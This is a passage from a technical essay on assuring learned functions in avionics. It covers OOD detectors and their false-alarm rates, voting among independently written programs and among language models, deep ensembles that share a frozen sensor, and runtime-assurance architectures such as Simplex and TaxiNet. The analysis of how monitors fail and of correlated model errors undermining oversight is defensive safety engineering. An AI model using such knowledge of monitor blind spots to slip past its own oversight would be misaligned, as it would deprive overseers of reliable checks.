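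They also found that detectors based on confidence often flag familiar images as unfamiliar when the images are only hard to classify. The largest-probability score reached an AUROC of 0.907 when the familiar images were ones the network had classified correctly, but only 0.677 when it had misclassified them. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, scored 0.897 in both cases.

These benchmarks mainly test whether detectors notice new kinds of object. A corrupted sensor usually sends a wrong value for a familiar quantity, so the percentages do not apply to air data. Detectors will probably still do worse on near shifts than on far ones, because a vane that reads one degree too high is harder to tell from cruise data than a 50-degree spike.

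### Corrupted images on the landing approach

Dario and colleagues measured how often detectors caught the errors of a runway-finding network. They tested the network on 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in its training set. They counted an answer as correct only if the predicted box closely matched the true runway, and by that standard the network was wrong on about 20% of the images.

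Their OOD detector computed four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flagged extreme values. They also tried a bounding-box monitor on the network's internal values and a check of the aeroplane's position and attitude against the design domain. Dario and colleagues give the results as shares of all images. Dividing by the numbers of wrong and correct answers makes them easier to compare:

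| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties (OOD) | 20% | 19% |
| Bounding box | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The image-property detector did hardly better than discarding one image in five at random. Its limits also did not transfer well to new runways. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cutoff for each limit. If 1% is cut off at both ends of all four ranges, the detector should flag at most about 8% of images like those in training, but it flagged 19% of the test images. Part of the excess may come from test images outside the design domain, since the training set excluded such images.

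They then damaged the images with too much brightness, two kinds of blur, fog, or random noise, each at three strengths. These are some of the results for the image-property detector:

| Damage | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% | 79% |
| Noise, small | 32% | 100% | Nearly 100% |
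| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores in the last two rows come from rejecting practically every image. The detector found the damage but could not identify which damaged images the network would get wrong. Rejecting everything is reasonable if such damage is rare and the aeroplane can do without the camera for a while, and Dario and colleagues accept it on those grounds. Frosted blur is more worrying, because it nearly doubled the network's error rate and left the four image properties looking normal.

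The bounding-box monitor, which had the best ratio on clean images, performed poorly on damaged ones. Under the strongest noise, it caught 6% of the wrong answers and rejected 46% of the correct ones. This may be because it examines only the runways the network has detected, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway completely. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

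A different monitor checks whether a network has found the parts of the picture it needs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) split the internal values of a runway network into 512 recurring patterns. Patterns that behaved the same way across four image sources counted as content (runway edges, for example), and those that changed with the source counted as style (such as haze or colour). A simple classifier using 34 of the patterns, most of them content, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set. The classifier therefore ranked the images well, but an AUROC doesn't give the false-alarm rate or the share of bad images caught at any particular threshold.

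### 4,500 false flags an hour

A false-flag rate of 5% is normal in the benchmarks and unusable in a cockpit. A detector that checks 25 inputs a second, the rate at which the A330's flight control computers sampled angle of attack, makes 90,000 checks an hour:

25 × 3,600 × 0.05 = 4,500 false flags per hour

The usual remedy in avionics is a persistence time. If the detector raises an alarm only after k flags in a row, and if each check is independent of the others, the number of false alarms per hour is about:

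90,000 × 0.05ᵏ

Requiring five flags in a row gives one false alarm in about 36 hours and delays the alarm by only 0.2 seconds. Requiring 25 gives about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ false alarms per hour, a rate so low that an engineer should doubt the assumption of independence.

Consecutive inputs are nearly identical. At 140 kt, an aeroplane 3 nautical miles from the runway moves less than 3 metres between two camera frames, which changes its distance to the runway by about 0.05%. If haze or an unusual runway surface causes a false flag in one frame, it will usually cause one in the next. Dario and colleagues had to keep images of the same runway together when they divided their data, because the images were so similar that a random split would have let the network train on near-copies of its validation images.

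As a simple model, suppose the overall rate is still 5%, but a false flag is followed by another 95% of the time. The 4,500 flags then arrive in about 225 runs an hour, each with an average length of 20 checks:

| Flags required in a row | Delay | False alarms per hour if independent | False alarms per hour if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | 0.03 | 183 |
| 10 | 0.4 s | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 142 |
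| 25 | 1 s | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 66 |

This detector would have to wait nearly ten seconds before raising an alarm to get down to one false alarm in 1,000 hours. Even that estimate is optimistic, because some causes of false alarms last for a whole approach. If a runway looks unlike any in the training set, the detector may flag every frame until touchdown, and no persistence time will help. Real faults are also rare. If a vane fails once in 100,000 hours, a detector with 66 false alarms an hour produces over 6 million false alarms for each real fault.

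A stricter threshold can help more than waiting. In the example with angle and airspeed, raising the limit on D² from 5.99 to 27.6 reduces the false-flag rate from 5% to one in a million, or about one every 11 hours. The aeroplane must then slow by 23 kt instead of 11 before the detector flags the frozen vane. This trade-off is reasonable, but the one-in-a-million rate holds only if healthy readings follow a normal distribution far into the extremes, and turbulence and manoeuvres produce many more outliers than that distribution predicts. The trade-off is worse for images, since the detectors already miss most near shifts at a 5% false-flag rate.

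### Detectors beside avionics monitors

A bounding box resembles a range check, and a Mahalanobis distance resembles a residual test. The main differences are where the limits come from and what an engineer can prove about them.

| | Avionics monitor | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the input with | Other sensors, physical limits or a written equation | Training examples or a summary of them |
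| Basis for the threshold | Sensor tolerances and what an aeroplane can physically do | Usually a percentile of the scores on familiar data |
| Faults it misses | Errors shared by the sources, or too small or slow for the limit | False data that resemble the training data, or differ in ways the network has not learned |
| Real conditions it may reject | Extreme states beyond the limit | Any state missing from the training data |
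| Evidence for a certifier | Analysis of listed failures, with tests at the limits | Measured rates for listed faults on flights not used in training |

The A330's pitot check has a limit of 30 kt in one second, which is based on how fast an airliner can slow down, so an engineer can defend it without collecting data. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of the training data has no such link to danger. It fixes the rate of false flags on data like the training set but leaves the rate of missed faults unknown. A box limit is even weaker in one respect, because it depends on the most extreme training example, so one recording from a flight with a bad vane could widen it.

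An alert from an avionics monitor is also usually easier to act on than an OOD flag. A mismatch with the inertial angle, for example, suggests that the vane is faulty. An OOD flag may mean a broken sensor, an unusual but real flight condition or a gap in the training data, and these call for different responses.

A detector's advantage over conventional checks is that it can find relationships between many sensors that nobody has written down, and so catch combinations of readings that no existing monitor covers. This makes it more useful as an addition to those checks than as a replacement.

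Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, testing alone is not enough to prove that software is free of errors, as Valentin and colleagues point out. In its guidance for learned systems, EASA asks for monitoring of the inputs, the outputs and the model's internal representation of the situation. Dario and colleagues consider rule-based checks of the design domain suitable for verification and certification. The arithmetic in a Mahalanobis or box detector is also simple enough to verify, but it is harder to show that high scores correspond to dangerous inputs.

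How much testing a detector needs depends on how much the aeroplane relies on it. Suppose a sensor fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and is catastrophic if the detector misses it. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the detector may miss no more than one fault in 10,000. If a detector catches all n independent test faults, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n, so they would need about 30,000 test faults with no misses. They could insert that many into recorded flights, provided the flights differ enough to count as independent, but the result would apply only to the kinds of fault they inserted. If the detector only backs up other defences and may miss one fault in 100, they would need about 300 test faults.

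## Voting among learned models

An OOD detector is unlikely to flag a vane that froze at an ordinary angle, because its readings look normal. A designer might instead run several learned models and compare their outputs, as an airliner compares readings from its vanes. Whether this helps depends on what the models share, such as sensors or training data.

### What each arrangement can reveal

A designer can duplicate the sensors, the models, or whole chains, each with its own sensor and model. In the examples here, the sensors are vanes and the models are networks that estimate airspeed.

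| Arrangement | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Three vanes, one network | One vane that disagrees with the others | Errors of the network; vanes that fail alike |
| One vane, three networks | Errors that only some networks make | A false but familiar angle; errors that all the networks make |
| Three separate chains of vane and network | A fault in one vane or one network | Vanes that fail alike; errors that all the networks make |

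When each vane feeds only its own network, a disagreement does not show whether the vane or the network is at fault. Running every network on every vane's reading would give nine estimates, which would usually be enough to tell. If all three networks give an odd result for vane 2, the vane is suspect, whereas an odd result from network 2 for all three vanes suggests a fault in that network.

Separate chains work best when they use different kinds of measurement. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* applies this to a written model rather than a learned one. To find simultaneous faults in several vanes or airspeed sensors, its method compares their readings with a model that uses only inertial measurements and makes no assumptions about the wing's lift. Airspeed faults are harder to find this way than vane faults, because a change of wind also alters the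 measured airspeed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers tried voting among programs long before they considered it for learned models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions on the same input and uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority is rarely wrong.

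Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

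Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program but only 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed. The first program failed every time the second did.

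Voting still helped. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.004% for groups of three programs, about one-seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, their published individual failure rates imply that voting would have reduced the rate about 600-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the groups' average failure rate by a factor of almost 40.

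### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, criticised the experiment, as did several former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said the programs came from a casual classroom exercise without proper development standards or enough testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had tested their own programs, and the 200 acceptance tests were only meant to check that each one was fit for the experiment.

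The critics also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs that found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the study counted faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

A larger study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs, and groups of three failed on 0.02%.

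The critics also objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. Knight and Leveson counted a group as failed if most of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. The critics said that such a group gives no wrong answer, because no answer has a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when it needs one has also failed.

Whether disagreement among versions of a program is useful depends on whether the aeroplane can do without the function they perform. The Airbus A310 runs two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnects the system if their outputs differ by too much for too long. The aeroplane can land safely without the system, so detecting a disagreement is useful even if nobody knows which program is wrong. The same reasoning applies to MCAS, because the Boeing 737 MAX can land safely without it. When a function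 must keep working, disagreement among the versions is little better than a wrong answer.

The programs in the experiment had at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications. But a manufacturer who relies on independence has to justify it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify it at the failure rates required of critical systems. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from the faults in the 27 programs that minor changes in how people develop software would do little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs.

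### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from five suppliers, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

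Many agents made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle around three points. They calculated the circle through all three, which is often larger than necessary. Among pairs of programs from different agents in which both failed at least once, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed the unusual failures, but a group still failed when two of its members made the same mistake.

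In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from 12 language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

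### How often learned models make the same mistake

In these experiments, learned models wrote the programs. Other researchers have compared the errors of learned models directly. The closest case to air data is *Ten Architectures, One Error*, a study of sensor readings by Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026). They trained ten kinds of model to identify land cover in an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths for each pixel. The models ranged from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to modern neural networks.

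In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. If each model had independently misclassified a quarter of the pixels, the expected number misclassified by all ten would have been less than one. On those 1,779 pixels, 83% of the wrong answers mistook one particular class for another. Faghih and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the two classes look too similar at the recorded wavelengths. A different architecture cannot recover information that the sensor did not capture. But all ten models learned from the same training pixels, so the study does not separate the effect of the sensor from that of the training data. It also covers only one image.

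Models that are usually right agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so researchers have to correct for accuracy. One measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe is error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. If two models are each right 90% of the time, c_exp is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If both are wrong on 5% of inputs instead of the expected 1%, c_obs is 0.90 and k is 0.44.

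This measure counts two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers, although a vote could reveal the difference. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure that also compares the models' answers and the probabilities they assign to them. By their measure, language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

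| Test | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,042 questions with four options | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the larger set of models, the rate at which two models gave the same answer when both were wrong was about 7 percentage points higher if they shared a developer and about 8 points higher if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when they shared neither. Models with different names may also be the same model. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

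*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines whether models are wrong together with whether they then give the same answer. In the example of two models with 90% accuracy, at least one is wrong on 15% of inputs, and both are wrong in one-third of those cases (5% of inputs). If they give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, comparing their answers misses 20% of the cases where at least one is wrong.

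Shared errors can make a vote among models less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

High confidence does not rule out a shared error. In a small test of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were highly consistent in the wrong answers they shared. These results come from multiple-choice questions and do not predict how often airspeed estimators would fail together, but they do show that using models from different developers is weak evidence of independence.

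### Five models agree on a frozen angle

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) describes a common type, the deep ensemble, in which engineers train the same network several times with different starting values or different parts of the data. The average of the outputs serves as the estimate, and their spread as a warning. For M models with outputs fᵢ and average f̄, the spread is:

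s = √( Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² / (M − 1) )

Suppose that an engineer trains five versions of the hypothetical airspeed network on angles of attack from 0 to 8 degrees. All five receive the same angle, and the system warns the crew if s exceeds 10 kt. The outputs are illustrative:

| Case | Angle received | Five estimates (kt) | Spread | True speed | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cruise | 2.5° | 459, 460, 461, 462, 463 | 1.6 kt | 461 kt | No |
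| Data spike | 50.6° | 60, 150, 220, 300, 330 | 110 kt | About 468 kt | Yes |
| Frozen vane, true angle 7° | 4° | 403, 404, 405, 406, 407 | 1.6 kt | 336 kt | No |

The five networks can give very different answers at 50.6 degrees, which is far outside their training data. At 4 degrees they all learned nearly the same correct relationship, so with the vane frozen there, they share an error of about 69 kt. Comparing their estimates can't reveal this error because it cancels out, as does an error shared by two vanes.

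Errors in the models themselves can stay hidden in the same way. If each model's error has a standard deviation σ and any two errors have a correlation ρ, then:

typical error of the average = σ √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M )

typical spread = σ √( 1 − ρ )

If five models have errors with a standard deviation of σ = 10 kt and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.9, their average is typically wrong by 9.6 kt, but the spread of their estimates is only 3.2 kt. As the errors become more alike, averaging removes less of the error and the spread shrinks. A small spread is therefore evidence of accuracy only if the models tend to make different errors.

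At least one model needs other inputs to detect the frozen vane. A sixth network might estimate speed from pitch attitude, engine thrust, altitude and weight, and return about 340 kt. The 65 kt gap would reveal a fault, but a majority vote of all six would discard the only good estimate, as the computers near Pamplona discarded the healthy vane. The designer should count the five networks as one source because they all depend on the same vane. A disagreement between the two sources is then enough to switch off a function like MCAS. The comparison would still miss an error in weight that affected both sources.

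### Training with false readings

Engineers can also train a single model to handle sensor faults by copying recorded flights, removing or falsifying one sensor's readings, and keeping the correct speed as the target. A missing reading can be marked so that the network ignores it, but a falsified one has no marker, so the network has to learn to rely less on that sensor or to detect when it conflicts with the others. This works only if the remaining inputs contain enough information to estimate the speed. The original airspeed network could not do so without the angle of attack, because load factor, weight and air density alone do not determine the speed.

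A simple calculation shows the benefit and the cost. Suppose a model combines two speed estimates, A from the vane and B from pitch and thrust:

speed = wA + (1 − w)B

The normal errors of A and B are independent, with standard deviations of 5 and 15 kt. On clean training data, the average squared error is smallest at w = 0.90. If a false vane reading shifts A by 60 kt in 10% of the training examples, upwards as often as downwards, the best weight falls to 0.37.

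| Situation | Error after clean training | Error after training with vane faults |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors healthy | 4.7 kt | 9.6 kt |
| False vane shifts A by 60 kt | About 54 kt | About 22 kt |
| False thrust reading shifts B by 60 kt | About 6 kt | About 38 kt |

Training with vane faults more than halves the error when the vane fails but doubles the error in normal operation. It also makes the model much more sensitive to a false thrust reading, a fault absent from training. A real network could do better by changing how much weight it gives each estimate when the two conflict, but it would have to learn from examples which one to discount. If only the vane was wrong in training, the network might learn to discount the vane in every conflict.

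An image experiment also suggests that the benefit depends on which faults the training includes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a detector that predicts when an image classifier is wrong. The detector uses the classifier's confidence and whether the classifier's answer changes when the image is slightly altered. On noisy images, adding the second signal raised the detection score by 0.13 if the detector had trained on the same type of noise. The gain was 0.067 if it had trained only on other types of noise, and disappeared if its training set had no noise.

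The model trained in the experiment detects errors rather than estimating a physical quantity, so the comparison with air data is only an analogy. Training on vanes frozen at some angles may well prepare a network for other frozen angles, but there is less reason to expect it to help with an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. To test this, engineers should leave whole types of fault out of the training set, as well as whole flights. Otherwise, a good test result may show only that the network has learned the faults its designers thought of.

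## Fallbacks and limits on authority for learned functions

Detectors, votes among models and training with false readings make a wrong output less likely but don't rule it out. Engineers can also limit the harm a wrong output does. In runtime assurance, a learned function controls the aircraft only while the aircraft passes a separate monitor's safety checks. Otherwise, a simpler, trusted function takes over.

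### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller protects a system run by a more capable but less trusted one. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. In 2001 Lui Sha applied the architecture to aerospace and summed it up as using simplicity to control complexity. ASTM, a standards organisation, published an aviation version in 2017.

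The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is for unmanned aircraft, although parts of it may suit crewed ones. It works like this:

1. The learned function calculates a command from its inputs.
2. An input manager checks the data that the monitor and the backup will use, for example by comparing measurements with each other.
3. The monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the command, or both with a trigger threshold.
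4. If the threshold is exceeded, a switch gives control to the backup, which the standard calls a recovery function.
5. The monitor may return control to the learned function once behaviour is acceptable again.

The protected function can be a person instead of software. ASTM's example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, where the pilot is the function that nobody can fully verify. The system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and gives it back when the flight path is clear of terrain.

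Runtime assurance moves the burden of proof from the learned function to the parts around it, including the monitor and the backup. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, those parts need the same level of assurance that the learned function would have needed. The backup may perform less well, but it must be safe wherever the learned function operates. This approach helps only if the monitor and backup are easier to verify than the learned function. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) asks whether engineers can always make them easier to verify.

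*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks safety while the system runs, so engineers don't have to prove in advance that the backup is safe. In a case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the checks and on the data they use.

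### Enough room for the backup

A backup needs time and space to work, so the monitor has to trigger before the aircraft reaches a dangerous state. For an aeroplane drifting sideways on a runway, the condition is:

θ ≤ B − ε − vt − d

θ is the measured distance from the centreline at which the monitor triggers, and B is the distance that the aeroplane must not exceed. ε is the largest measurement error, v the sideways speed, t the delay before the backup acts, and d the sideways distance covered while the backup stops the aeroplane.

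Suppose B is 6 m and ε is 1.3 m. The aeroplane points 10 degrees away from the runway direction, the delay is 1 second, and the brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second.

| Taxi speed | Drift during the delay | Drift while braking | Latest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 3.7 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.9 m | 2.2 m | 1.7 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.7 m | 8.7 m | None |

Above about 6.4 m/s, the backup would act too late even if the monitor triggered it while the aeroplane was on the centreline. At 5 m/s the backup would act in time, but false alarms are likely. An aeroplane 1.5 m from the centreline could appear to be 2.8 m away, which would trigger the backup even though the aeroplane was in no danger.

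ASTM handles such limits with coverage. The designer lists the conditions in which at least one monitor works and those in which at least one backup works. The learned function may operate only in conditions on both lists, which in this example means below 6.4 m/s. On Turkish Airlines 1951, a backup that took over at the stall would have been outside its coverage, because recovery needed more height than the aeroplane had left.

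Sometimes the learned function has to behave differently to keep the backup usable. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated a drone that could land if its camera system failed, but not on a busy road. Their controller slowed the drone before the road and sent it across only after finding a path that allowed a safe landing on the far side. With a controller that looked for a landing place only after the camera system had failed, the drone came down on the road.

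### When to give control back

An aircraft may be back within its limits only because the backup is flying it. If the sensor is still wrong, the learned function will repeat its error as soon as it regains control. ASTM tells designers to prevent frequent switching, or "chattering", but leaves the method to them. Designers could set the return threshold well inside the trigger threshold, require a waiting period, or keep the backup in control after a certain number of takeovers.

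On Air France 447, the flight-director bars reappeared automatically with a new and unsuitable target, which shows the danger of restoring a function automatically. A rule for restoring one should therefore require evidence that the original fault has gone. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can provide some of this evidence if unfamiliar images caused the problem, but it may score the readings from a frozen angle-of-attack vane as normal.

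### TaxiNet

Boeing's TaxiNet is an experimental neural network for keeping an aeroplane on the centreline as it taxis. It estimates the aeroplane's distance from the centreline, and the angle between its heading and the line, from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing wanted the aeroplane to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

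Corrupted images can prevent this kind of tracking. In a test of TaxiNet without a monitor, *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel. The simulated aeroplane, a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s, started 5 m from the centreline at a 10-degree angle. The researchers could not show that, after 100 m, it would be within 1 m of the centreline at least 90% of the time.

#### Monitors that use other sensors

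Collins Aerospace built a runtime assurance system around Boeing's taxiing platform, partly with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. Cofer describes three monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline without the network:

| Monitor | How it estimates position | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional image processing | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
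| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | If neither of the others is available |

The system can slow or stop the aeroplane. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aeroplane stops on the runway less often. A fourth monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data and helps determine when normal taxiing can resume.

The engineers tested the system by deliberately using badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to guide the aeroplane at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened to keep the aeroplane safe. Cofer gives no failure rates, so the demonstrations are evidence that the system can work, but not of how reliably it works.

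#### A guard inside the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested a guard that examines values inside TaxiNet and rejects an image when those values match patterns linked to large errors. If an image is rejected, the system takes another, and aborts after a set number of rejections in a row.

The guard accepted 82.1% of 11,108 images. The researchers sorted headings into three classes (straight, left and right), and their counts show how much the guard helped:

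| | All images | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 11,108 | 9,125 | 1,983 |
| Heading class correct | 70.0% | 76.0% | 42.4% |

The guard caught about 34% of the wrong headings and rejected 11% of the correct ones. Accuracy for distance from the centreline rose less than heading accuracy did, from 62.4% to 65.8%. In a simplified model of the whole system, the guard also made the aeroplane less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far.

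Taking another image helps if the failure is brief, but the same glare or rain can spoil several images in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that conditions in service match those in their images, so their results don't show how the guard would perform in unfamiliar weather.

#### Rain, snow and darkness

Sinha and colleagues at Stanford University trained their own taxiing network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then tested it in unfamiliar weather in a flight simulator. In one set of 20 runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, the position estimates became much worse, and the aeroplane ran off the runway every time.

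Their monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its out-of-distribution (OOD) score, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They set the threshold using 100 practice runs in which a supervisor knew the aeroplane's true position. In each run where the network's error exceeded 1.3 m or 7 degrees, they recorded the score at that moment, then chose a threshold that would have caught nearly all of these failures.

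The researchers tested the system on 900 new runs with a mix of weather and darkness. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aeroplane never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it stopped, it would have left the runway without the fallback. The rate of false stops was close to zero, even when they reduced the permitted risk to 5%.

These are good results for a detector, partly because the practice runs included the same kinds of weather as the tests. The mathematical guarantee becomes weaker if conditions change between the two. It also requires many examples of failure. For a permitted miss rate δ, the number of recorded failures n must satisfy:

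n > 1/δ − 1

To limit the miss rate to 5%, the method needs at least 20 recorded failures, and to limit it to one in a million, it needs a million. With fewer, it can meet the limit only by always raising an alarm. The method could support a backup system, but it could not on its own provide the evidence required where a failure would be catastrophic.

#### Collision avoidance and later work

Boeing and Collins also worked on a neural network that steers an aircraft away from others. Cofer (2023) reports that a mathematical analysis found an unintended case in which the network did not turn away from an approaching aircraft that was already at the minimum distance. A monitor that measures the distance directly could catch this even if nobody knew about the flaw beforehand, provided it acts early enough. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*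 (2023) cites a 2022 paper by Cofer, Sattigeri and colleagues on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance.

The 2026 runway-image tests by Dario and colleagues suggest that generic monitors are not ready for this role, because they reject too many correct answers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, still proposes using a Simplex design to limit a learned controller's authority, rather than trying to make the controller itself fully verifiable.

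### When the safety function reads the bad sensor

The main objection to runtime assurance is that the monitor and backup may use the same false data as the function they protect against. On the A321 near Pamplona, the protection that pushed the nose down was a safety function, and its design closely matches the pattern:

| Part of runtime assurance | A321 near Pamplona |
|---|---|
| Function under supervision | The pilots' control of the aeroplane |
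| Monitor | Compared the measured angle of attack with a threshold |
| Backup | Lowered the nose |
| Condition for stopping | Measured angle falls to the threshold |

With two vanes frozen, the monitor triggered although the wing was not near a stall, and the condition for it to stop could not be met. On Qantas 72, too, protective functions commanded the nose down in response to a false angle of attack. The supervised function was working properly on both flights, so taking control away from it created the danger. The same could happen to a learned model that correctly estimates speed from inertial data if its monitor relies on frozen vanes.

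ASTM requires the input manager to check the data, and allows the monitor and backup to use only data that pass. But voting is one of the checks it suggests, and near Pamplona the frozen vanes outvoted the correct one. A false angle of attack could therefore pass the check and reach the monitor.

A shared sensor also invalidates a reliability calculation that assumes independent failures, as a shared cause does for three vanes. Suppose a learned function fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup miss one failure in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the combined rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If 1% of the learned function's failures come from a sensor fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, the rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and better monitoring software would not reduce it.

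A monitor can also fail because of software it shares with the learned part of the system. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says that engineers need assurance that no failure of the learned part can make the monitor fail. If the monitor depends on software that prepares data for the learned part, that software needs as much assurance as the monitor.

### Different sensors, less authority and simpler backups

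Giving a monitor different sensors can help it catch errors, but does not guarantee that it is independent. In the Collins system, GPS and inertial measurements can reveal a camera error. However, the system uses the computer-vision estimate to correct the GPS position, and the inertial monitor takes its starting point from whichever of the other two is better. A false camera estimate could therefore spread to all three monitors. Engineers have to trace the source of each value, including its corrections and starting values, before they count two monitors as independent.

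Another reply is to limit how far or how fast an automatic function can move a control. On Qantas 72, the false angle produced a nose-down elevator command of 10 degrees. The effect of two alternative limits, with illustrative values, would be:

| Situation | No limit | At most 0.5° per second | At most 1° in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False angle lasting 2 seconds | 10° | 1° | 1° |
| False angle lasting 15 seconds | 10° | 7.5° | 1° |
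| Real stall, after 2 seconds | 10° | 1° | 1° |

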